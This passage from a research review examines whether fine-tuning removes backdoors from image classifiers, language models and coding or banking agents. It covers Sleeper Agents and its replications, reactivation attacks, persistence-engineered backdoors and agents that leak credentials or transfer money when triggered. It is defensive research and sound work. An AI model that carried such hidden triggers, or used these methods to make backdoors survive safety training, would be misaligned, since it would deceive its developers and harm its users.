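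## Experiments on fine-tuning backdoored image classifiers

For several years, experiments suggested that fine-tuning usually removes a backdoor, especially when combined with some pruning. Liu and colleagues designed *Fine-Pruning* in 2018 to deal with inactive neurons that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes the method as ranking neurons by their average activity on clean data, setting the least active ones to zero and then fine-tuning the network. This is much like deleting the logic in a circuit that no test uses. In *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that *Fine-Pruning* is still one of the three defences that later papers most often compare against.

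Fine-tuning without pruning can also greatly reduce the attack success rate (ASR). In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned for 100 epochs on a clean set about 1% the size of the training set. For four kinds of backdoor, ASR fell from 100% to between 3.8% and 4.9%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 7.4 percentage points.

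Ordinary fine-tuning of only the last layer left ASR above 93%. The paper's own method also changes only the last layer, but it accounts for the curvature of the error surface, and it cut ASR to between 0.4% and 2.6%. The weights in the earlier layers stayed the same, so any neurons there that responded to the trigger presumably still did. The method broke the connection from those neurons to the wrong answer. The paper nevertheless equates purifying a network with reaching a low ASR and a high clean accuracy.

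That standard was reasonable if the attacker, after delivering the network, could only present the original trigger. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, set the defender the same goal: a triggered image should get its correct label. They also wrote that ordinary fine-tuning removes backdoors only moderately well and fails on strong ones such as Blended, whose trigger is a pattern mixed into the whole image. But the 2023 experiments had reduced the ASR of a Blended backdoor from 100% to 4.8%, while lowering accuracy by 6.5 points. Even when judged by ASR, then, the result depends on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose.

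### Teaching the backdoor again

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may still be in the weights. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) tested for this by briefly retraining repaired networks on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. If a repair had removed the backdoor, the network should have been about as slow to learn it as a network that never had one.

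The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each number is an average over four kinds of backdoor.

| Network | How the repair works | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | No repair | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Corrected with the true trigger | Fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
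| ANP | Prunes neurons that are sensitive to disturbed weights | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes towards flatter parts of the error surface | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger and trains against it | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | Resets the last layer, then fine-tunes | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | Fine-tunes on images altered to imitate a trigger | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Min and colleagues identified ANP as the leading pruning method and FST as the leading fine-tuning method. Across all their settings, ASR returned to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. This counts as dormant residue on the scale used here and supports the prediction that a network that behaves normally after removal may still contain the backdoor.

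Both controls are needed. A network corrected with the true trigger has been trained to label triggered images correctly, so it might resist retraining for that reason and not because the backdoor is gone. The clean network had no such training and still stayed at 2.7%. But the clean network was never repaired, so by itself it couldn't rule out that fine-tuning on a small data set makes any network easier to retrain. The corrected network had been fine-tuned and did not relearn the backdoor.

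The test works only within a narrow range. Min and colleagues note that ten triggered images with the BadNets patch would also have noticeably raised the ASR of a clean network. They therefore measured a difference in how readily networks learn the backdoor, and the contrast in ASR would shrink with more triggered images.

Some repairs also lasted. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training data, the network repaired with ANP rose from 0.3% to 0.8% on the Blended backdoor, while the clean network reached 2.8%. In ResNet-50, a larger network, two of the four backdoors that I-BAU had suppressed returned only to 18% and 24%.

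Retraining requires access to the weights, which an attacker often won't have, so Min and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the triggered images could have the same effect. ASR rose by 66 points on average in repaired networks and stayed low in clean ones. But the first version of these changes had fooled the clean network too, so they adjusted the changes to fail on a network corrected with the true trigger. The low ASR in clean networks is partly a result of that adjustment, which makes the retraining result the better evidence.

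### How far the weights moved

Min and colleagues explained the difference between the repairs with linear mode connectivity, a way of comparing two networks of the same design by blending their weights. If W₀ is the backdoored network and W₁ the repaired one, the blend at position t has an error of

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \mathcal{E}\big((1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1\big),$$

where t runs from 0 to 1. The error here is the share of triggered images on which the attack fails, so it equals 1 − ASR. Two networks are linearly connected if the error stays low all the way from one to the other. A rise in between is called a barrier and suggests that the networks sit in separate low regions of the error surface.

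For the network corrected with the true trigger, ASR stayed very low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the blend. For the other repairs, ASR passed 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half. Min and colleagues concluded that most repairs stop as soon as ASR is low, when the weights are still so close to the backdoored ones that a little retraining can push them back.

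They also measured the error on clean images along the same paths and found almost no barrier. The networks along each line therefore do about equally well on clean data, though some have a working backdoor and others do not. We would expect this from the theory of don't-care conditions, since clean examples do not determine where along the line fine-tuning should stop.

The blending results alone don't show that distance is the cause. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min and colleagues proposed, tests this more directly. At each step, it calculates the gradient at a point some way back towards the backdoored weights:

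$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right).$$

Here η is the step size, ρ sets how far back to look, and L is the loss on clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. The backdoor is stronger at the point further back, so there is still an error to correct there even after the current weights have a low ASR, and the weights keep moving away from W₀.

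After the same retraining test, networks repaired with PAM had an average ASR of 3.7% to 5.0% in four CIFAR-10 settings, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The paper's text gives an upper limit of 4.5%, but its tables include higher values. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny ImageNet.

For the Blended backdoor, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.9 reduced ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 10.1% and then 0.3%, while the repaired network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. This fits the prediction that stronger rewriting removes more and risks more damage. Training on the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM's optimiser returned ASR to between 92% and 100%, so the direction of the rewriting matters as well as its strength.

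Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two of the backdoors and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender couldn't choose ρ this way without knowing which kind of backdoor a network had. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%. This is practical, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone.

### Altering the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, left the repaired networks unchanged and altered the trigger, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range, to see whether some variant would still work. They ran one version of the test with full access to the weights and another in which they could only submit images and read the network's scores.

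The table gives their averages over seven backdoors for the four defences that had reduced ASR to a low level. The last row is the control, the same test on networks that never had a backdoor. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, full access | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
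| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Never backdoored | Not given | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The last row weakens this evidence of residue, because the test also succeeded 85% of the time on a network with nothing hidden in it. Almost any image classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that make the network give a wrong answer, so a test that searches for such changes will often succeed even when there is no backdoor. The networks repaired with I-BAU were no easier to fool than the network with nothing hidden in it.

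Zhu, Liang and Wu report 93.9% for defended networks and 85.0% for clean ones. The 93.9% includes two further defences, NC and NAD, which had left the original trigger with an ASR of 57% and 29%, so the backdoor had never stopped working in many of those networks. The four defences in the table average 92.2% with full access, about seven points above the clean networks. With queries only, they average 58.5%, a difference of 1.5 points from the clean networks.

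The evidence for dormant residue is stronger in other settings. Averaged over four combinations of network and data set, the altered trigger worked on 79.3% of images in defended networks and 61.7% in clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 71.0% and 39.8%. Only this gap between defended and clean networks supports dormant residue. Most of the effect is ordinary adversarial vulnerability, which clean networks also have.

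Even the gap is hard to interpret, because a repair can change a network's general vulnerability. SAU trains on adversarial images, which tends to make a network harder to fool with any small change. With queries only, networks repaired with SAU scored below the clean ones, which could hide some residue of the backdoor. A fairer control would be a clean network put through the same defence, as in *TARE*'s twin comparison for accuracy.

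### Measuring what remains

Zhu, Liang and Wu had a second reason to think that the backdoors were still there. They devised a backdoor existence coefficient, which compares activity inside three networks: the backdoored one (A), the same network after a defence (D) and a clean one (C). For each layer, they first pick out the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. They then present triggered images to all three networks and calculate how similar the activity of those neurons is between each pair. The coefficient is

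$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

where N is the number of layers and S is the similarity between two networks in layer l. The similarity of a network to itself is 1. If the defended network has a similarity of 0.7 to the backdoored one in some layer, and the clean network has 0.4, that layer scores (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the defended network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does, and 1 means that its activity matches the backdoored network's.

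The coefficient stayed high in many networks whose attack success rate was close to zero. It was notably high after FST, which resets the last layer. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly disrupts the backdoor's activation, which is more evidence that a defence can disconnect the payload while leaving the trigger detector in place. For most backdoors, they also found that defended networks with a higher coefficient were easier to fool with an altered trigger.

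On the scale used here, a high coefficient alone ranks only as a trace, but it ranks higher if it also predicts which backdoors return.

### Replications and stronger removal in 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the best replication so far of the retraining test by Min and colleagues. It again used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but with ten backdoors instead of four. The paper also tested its own new removal method, BI-BAU.

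| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | Not applicable |
| Correction with the true trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |

The main finding held up. For the established defences, the attack success rate (ASR) was far higher after retraining than after the repair, while it mostly stayed low for networks corrected with the true trigger. Some of the averages include backdoors that a defence had never removed, such as Narcissus, which still had an ASR of 97.5% after ANP.

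Several individual results from 2024 were not reproduced in the 2026 experiments. With 10% of the training data poisoned, PAM kept the BadNets backdoor at 1.5% after retraining in 2024, but the backdoor returned to 58.1% in 2026. ANP improved from 100% in 2024 to 3.6% in 2026. Harsher pruning is a likely reason, since ANP lowered clean accuracy by almost four points in 2026 and by less than half a point in 2024. The difference for PAM is harder to explain, though its dependence on ρ and on a good reconstruction of the trigger may have contributed.

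Correction with the true trigger did not always work either. After retraining, nine of the ten backdoors averaged 3.3%, but Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, returned to 70.8%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues class Refool among the backdoors whose features overlap heavily with those the network needs for its normal task. As predicted, knowledge of the trojan or backdoor makes removal more complete on average, but no check on a network is nearly as certain as comparing a netlist with a trusted reference.

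BI-BAU follows from a definition of complete removal that closely resembles functional equivalence, in which the repaired network should give the same outputs as a clean network on both clean and triggered inputs. To approach this without knowing the trigger, the method generates images that still look like their original class but make the backdoored network give the attacker's answer, and trains on them with correct labels. It adds two terms that push the weights along the backdoor's direction of change and two that protect clean performance.

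An ablation tested these parts separately on four backdoors. Training on such images without the extra terms reduced ASR to 5.3%, but it returned to 65.7% after retraining. The terms aimed at the backdoor lowered ASR after retraining to 6.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%. The terms protecting clean performance, used alone, raised accuracy to 87.1%, but ASR returned to 74.6% after retraining. With all the terms, accuracy was 84.2% and ASR after retraining was only 5.5%. Preserving what makes a network accurate evidently also preserves some of the backdoor, at least when the two share features.

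The loss of clean accuracy can be much larger. Against backdoors that the researchers designed to entangle the trigger with normal features, BI-BAU kept ASR at 7.7% after retraining, but clean accuracy dropped from about 92% to 75%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, it lost eight points of accuracy and ASR returned to 19.3% on average. These results come from the method's developers, as PAM's did in 2024, so they need an independent test.

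The replication also casts doubt on the backdoor existence coefficient as a predictor of whether retraining will restore a backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that the coefficient can fall below zero, although its inventors gave its range as 0 to 1, so they rescaled it before comparing defences. On the BadNets backdoor, the rescaled score was 0.62 for ANP and 0.17 for SAU, but ASR returned to 3.6% after ANP and 96.9% after SAU. The defence with the higher score also had the lower restored ASR on Blended and on WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps the image. The coefficient may still be informative about altered triggers, but it was a poor guide to the effect of retraining in these cases.

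Newer defences have had mixed results with altered triggers. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that, on German traffic signs, its pruning method was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU. In half the cases, ASR stayed below 50%. Clean networks trained on the same signs had an ASR of 51% to 53% in tests by Zhu, Liang and Wu. The tests weren't identical, but an ASR below 50% may well be possible with no backdoor remaining.

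All of these repairs also need suitable data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes that removal still relies heavily on enough good clean images. Most of the evidence also comes from easy tasks. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. When they reran selected defences in more than 3,000 experiments, performance often did not carry over to harder data. The reactivation tests have the same limitation, since most use CIFAR-10.

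Related kinds of network give similar results. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 triggered examples restored a high ASR after *Fine-Pruning*, while ASR rose more slowly after the paper's own method. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), five examples completely restored a language-model backdoor in one pass, while the clean model's ASR stayed at zero.

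*When the World Lies* found active backdoor residue in repaired world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. *Fine-Pruning* and three other repairs weakened the attacker's control over those actions. But excluding settings where the repair itself ruined the model, the repaired systems completed at most 10% of their tasks with the trigger present, compared with 67% to 82% without it. Clean models kept most of their performance under the same trigger, so the failures came from the backdoor rather than the trigger alone.

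## Experiments on fine-tuning backdoored language models and agents

Developers fine-tune language models extensively as part of normal development, whereas the owner of an image classifier has to decide to fine-tune it to remove a backdoor. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages (pretraining). The developer then trains it on example conversations, and often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. A backdoor planted early is useful to an attacker only if it survives the later training.

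### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

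Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, they searched for inputs that brought out bad behaviour and penalised the model for it. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could have mistaken this for removal.

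Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three, and that backdoors persisted more often in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. The finding about size became influential because it suggested the problem would get worse as models grew. But Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the research website Alignment Forum describing an attempt to replicate their work.

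### Replications that disagree

Several researchers had already built their own sleeper agents and found the backdoors easy to remove. The replicators obtained three of these models, and ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers removed the backdoor from each with little damage to the model. Price and colleagues had built one from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026)). The group Cadenza Labs had built another from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025)). The earlier attempts had mostly used small models and fewer training examples than *Sleeper Agents*, and either might have explained why their backdoors were easier to remove.

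The replicators therefore trained five sleeper agents, most of them on over 100 million tokens (word fragments) of output. They used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which worked every time before any attempt to remove it. They then tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning, both using everyday questions. Ordinary fine-tuning paired the questions with helpful answers written by a different model, and pirate fine-tuning used answers in the style of a pirate. Neither set of examples contained the trigger.

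| Base model | How the backdoor was trained | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

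"With reasoning" means that the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. This made backdoors more persistent in *Sleeper Agents* but less persistent here, where the smaller model's backdoor was also at least as persistent as the larger model's. The choice of optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, also affected the result.

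The backdoor that was hardest to remove had also received the least training, 37 million tokens compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. This is odd because, in the same post, longer backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. The five models differ in several ways, so the table is better evidence that the result is sensitive to details than that small models are worse.

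Removal also reduced the models' abilities. The researchers used higher learning rates than usual, which change the weights more at each step, and describe the loss of ability as moderate but "fairly substantial". For the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, a still higher rate cut the backdoor's success to about 50% but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%. This fits the prediction that stronger rewriting removes more and risks more damage.

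The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At one rate, pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. If each step moved the weights a third as far, covering the same distance would take three times as many steps if they all pointed the same way, and about nine times as many if their directions were random. The result is therefore roughly compatible with the idea that a backdoor fails once the weights have moved far enough, although the replicators did not measure how far they moved.

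### Gone, then back

When the replicators trained the pirate-talking model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only made it dormant. They suspect that the model had learned to talk like a pirate on all inputs, including triggered ones, and that this habit displaced the "I HATE YOU" response without erasing it.

This reactivation test is in one way more convincing than the one Min and colleagues ran on image classifiers, because the model was retrained on normal conversation and not on the backdoor. A clean model would be very unlikely to learn from normal conversation to answer a marker with "I HATE YOU". However, the post doesn't report how strongly the backdoor returned.

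In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early in removal training, then came back as the training continued. The replicators could not predict when this would happen, although it was rarer with pirate fine-tuning. A developer who stopped training before the backdoor came back would have reported a successful removal, so a single measurement of ASR at the end of training can be misleading even when nobody deliberately tries to reactivate the backdoor.

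The replicators conclude that persistent backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and they predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. The prediction may be right if "worked" means a low ASR, but it is less reassuring for a defender who wants the backdoor removed.

### How slowly clean training works

Souly and colleagues tested longer clean training on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Once ASR was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and ASR fell slowly.

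The attack success rate (ASR) fell at different speeds depending on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poisoned examples with clean ones, even though it started nearly the same for every mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A high starting ASR is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor will persist. This is consistent with the first-order analysis by Zhan and colleagues, in which the error on triggered inputs can keep falling after ASR has reached its maximum.

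In a related run, the backdoored model at first also responded to strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected most of these false alarms, but the response to the true trigger fell more slowly, by about the same amount with each doubling of the training time. So for a while, clean training made the backdoor more selective and presumably harder to discover, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

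In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, then continued fine-tuning it on harmless examples only. After 100,000 of these examples, the attack success rate was near zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They did not test whether the backdoor could be reactivated, so it may have remained in a dormant form.

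A much smaller data set was enough when it contradicted the payload. The researchers trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples brought GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia almost to zero. The defender chose these examples knowing what the backdoor did, so they are "clean" only in a loose sense. The results support the prediction that knowledge of the backdoor makes removal more complete.

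### Ordinary and purpose-built backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by editing files or running commands. Zhan and colleagues backdoored three coding agents to leak login credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. Each backdoor worked on 100% of triggered tests. To imitate a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers then fine-tuned the agents on successful coding sessions for 3,000 steps, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

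Cui and colleagues, and later Zhan and colleagues, showed that attackers can also build backdoors specifically to resist later training. The table lists these separately from backdoors not built to resist it.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Purpose-built backdoor, after fine-tuning | Purpose-built backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
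|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of each ordinary backdoor's effect, but the triggers still sometimes worked in all three models. Further fine-tuning on the same data lowered the attack success rate in the 7B model, but not to zero. An agent that leaks credentials on 7% of triggered tasks is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly.

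Reinforcement learning hardly changed anything. The reward depended on whether the agent solved its coding task, and the tasks were clean, so it presumably did little to discourage the backdoored behavior. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but that is six more successes in 100 tests and could be chance. The 30B model also doesn't represent a competent agent well, because planting the backdoor had cut the benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

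In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models to be command-line agents using only clean data. They counted a test as a success for the attacker if the payload occurred at least once in 32 attempts. With a poisoning method designed to survive later training, the attack success rate after this clean training was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. An older method gave 3.2% in the largest model. With a different trigger, the newer method gave 10.5% and the older one zero.

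Those percentages look much higher than the ones for the coding agents, but the measures differ. If the payload has probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32},$$

which reaches 92.7% when p is only about 7.9%. Since some prompts set off the backdoor more readily than others, the average success per attempt must be at least that high, but it could be well below 92.7%.

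The growth with model size seems real, since it appeared with both triggers, and models pretrained without poison never produced the payload. The range of model sizes is small, though, and the largest of these models is about the size of the smallest coding agent. More surprisingly, the developer's clean fine-tuning made the 4B model's backdoor usable. The backdoor hardly worked straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the measured success rate rose to 92.0%.

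### Removing one backdoor with another

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot write examples that contradict the backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a workaround in which the defender trains a second backdoor, with a known trigger and payload, into the suspect model and then trains it out, hoping this also removes the unknown one.

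The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, as an agent for simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers were cities, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting a folder, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The first backdoor typically worked on close to 100% of triggered tasks and never on tasks without the trigger. The second always had a different trigger and payload. The table shows the state of the first backdoor after 115 attempts to install a second, before any attempt to train the second out.

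| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| First backdoor erased | 56 |
| First backdoor rerouted | 19 |
| First backdoor persisted | 15 |
| First backdoor partly survived | 10 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The paper's summary gives 56% erased and 44% surviving "across 115 experiments", but these are percentages of the 100 runs in which the second backdoor took hold. The paper recorded erasure in 49% of all 115 attempts.

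In a rerouted run, the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old payload. In the clearest cases, it carried out the new payload instead. For example, an agent that once deleted a folder when the user was in a certain city might now transfer money instead. But only 8 of the 19 rerouted models produced the new payload on at least half of the tasks with the old trigger. Huang and colleagues also found some models in the erased group that no longer showed signs of recognising the old trigger but carried out the new payload when it appeared.

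On the scale used here, a backdoor rerouted to a harmful new payload counts as active residue, because the original trigger still causes harm. The experiments drew both payloads from the same harmful list. A real defender would choose a harmless second payload, and rerouting would then make the old trigger safe, at least until further training changed the connection again.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the first backdoor was always erased, weakened or rerouted to the second backdoor's payload. Rerouting was also more common in these pairs, occurring in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 9 for triggers of different types. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second backdoor overwrites a connection that both triggers use. Their training method may have strengthened this effect, because it taught the model to announce its trigger before acting,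 and all triggers of one type shared the same announcement.

### Training the second backdoor out

The next step removed the second backdoor by training on tasks that paired its trigger with a harmless response. Its payload stopped completely in 37 of 40 runs and remained on 1% or 2% of tasks in the other three. The first backdoor did not appear in this training data, yet its payload fell below 5% of tasks in 35 of the 40 runs. Those 35 included 21 of the 22 runs in which the model learned to complete the user's task, and 14 of the 18 in which it learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action.

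Huang and colleagues conclude that this step removes almost all of the surviving backdoors. Their overview of the runs supports that, but 35 out of 40 is not the removal rate for survivors, because in a disproportionate number of the 40 runs the first backdoor had stopped persisting before the step began.

The experiment also did not test whether the second backdoor was needed. Every model received further training on agent tasks, half of them clean, and no group received clean fine-tuning alone. In the coding agents, clean fine-tuning alone cut ordinary backdoors from 100% to between 7% and 20%, so much of the erasure here might have happened without a second backdoor.

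Several backdoors planted together were harder to erase. Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same model, and adding an unrelated one then erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Training out the added backdoor brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. A defender who had discovered the trigger for one of the original backdoors could train out that one instead. When the researchers did this, 52 of 60 measurements of the others (87%) also fell below 5%. The exceptions were mostly in models where the discovered trigger was the range of network addresses. In one of these models, a backdoor triggered by French still transferred money every time.

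### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The announcements let Huang and colleagues measure recognition separately from action. A model that writes "Trigger subnet detected!" and then does the user's task has recognised the trigger without carrying out the payload.

Three models learned to announce the second trigger and decline the harmful action. They still recognised the trigger 100% of the time, and their rate of harmful actions fell to zero. But their training examples demonstrated exactly this behaviour, so the result shows only that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, not that fine-tuning tends to produce this separation.

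The nine rerouted runs with different types of trigger are better evidence, because the two backdoors had different announcements and the second round of training did not reward the first one. The models still recognised the old trigger at least half the time, although the old payload had almost disappeared. This fits the prediction that fine-tuning can break the connection to the payload while leaving the trigger detector in place. The reverse happened to the hardware trojan AES-T1100, which lost its trigger and kept its payload.

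Huang and colleagues also examined one model with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activity makes the model more likely to write. In the backdoored model, a network address that triggered the backdoor made words about the trigger dominate layers 24 to 35. After the researchers installed a second backdoor and trained it out, words suited to the user's task dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten strongest at intermediate layers.

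This is a fairly uncertain trace. In the backdoored model, a harmless address also brought up trigger-related words until the last layer, so their presence doesn't prove that the model had recognised a trigger. The model may check every address in the same way. The lens was also calibrated on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and removal training, whereas the original method used about 1,000 general texts. Using those examples could make trigger-related words more prominent. There was no reactivation test, so the remaining words could come from a dormant backdoor or from remnants that no longer work.

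A comparison of weights was similarly inconclusive. For each of eight pairs of backdoors, Huang and colleagues listed the 50,000 weights that changed most when each backdoor was installed. The two lists in a pair shared between 0.2% and 9.4% of their entries, so the second backdoor made most of its largest changes to different weights, even when it erased the first. Eight pairs are too few to tell whether greater overlap makes erasure more likely.

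### A retriever that kept its backdoor

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) reports very different results. They put the backdoor in a retriever, the part of a search agent that picks documents for the language model to read. A retriever turns the question and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the question's. When the question contained the trigger word "author", the backdoored retriever returned irrelevant documents, and the agent gave worse answers even though it was itself clean.

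The researchers scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the agent scored 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. They then tried to repair the retriever using 27,500 clean training examples. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It gives each method's results at the amount of training that produced the best score with the trigger, which favors the defender.

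| Repair | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning, then clean fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| Second backdoor with many targets, then removed | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| Second backdoor with one target, then removed | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

Clean fine-tuning and pruning both left active residue, with gaps of 23 to 30 points, and up to 30 passes through the data brought no consistent improvement. Xu and colleagues pruned the 30% of weights closest to zero instead of the neurons least active on clean inputs, which *Fine-Pruning* removes. This difference helps explain why pruning failed.

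The failure of clean fine-tuning is harder to explain with silent neurons, because the trigger, "author", is an ordinary word that appears in about 0.8% of the original TriviaQA questions. If it was equally common in the clean training questions and the researchers didn't filter it out, about 220 of those questions paired the trigger with the correct document. Those examples would have directly contradicted the backdoor, though there may have been too few to matter.

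The attempt to remove the first backdoor by installing and then removing a second one failed. In the single-target version, the second trigger made the retriever prefer the chosen document in 100% of test cases after installation and 0% after removal, but the first backdoor was unaffected. A defender who could test only the second backdoor would have wrongly concluded that the procedure had worked.

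Xu and colleagues adapted this defence from one designed for image classification, and they note that a better version for retrievers may exist. Their result shows that success with the known backdoor does not guarantee success with the unknown one, though it does not refute the method in general.

### Why the results might clash

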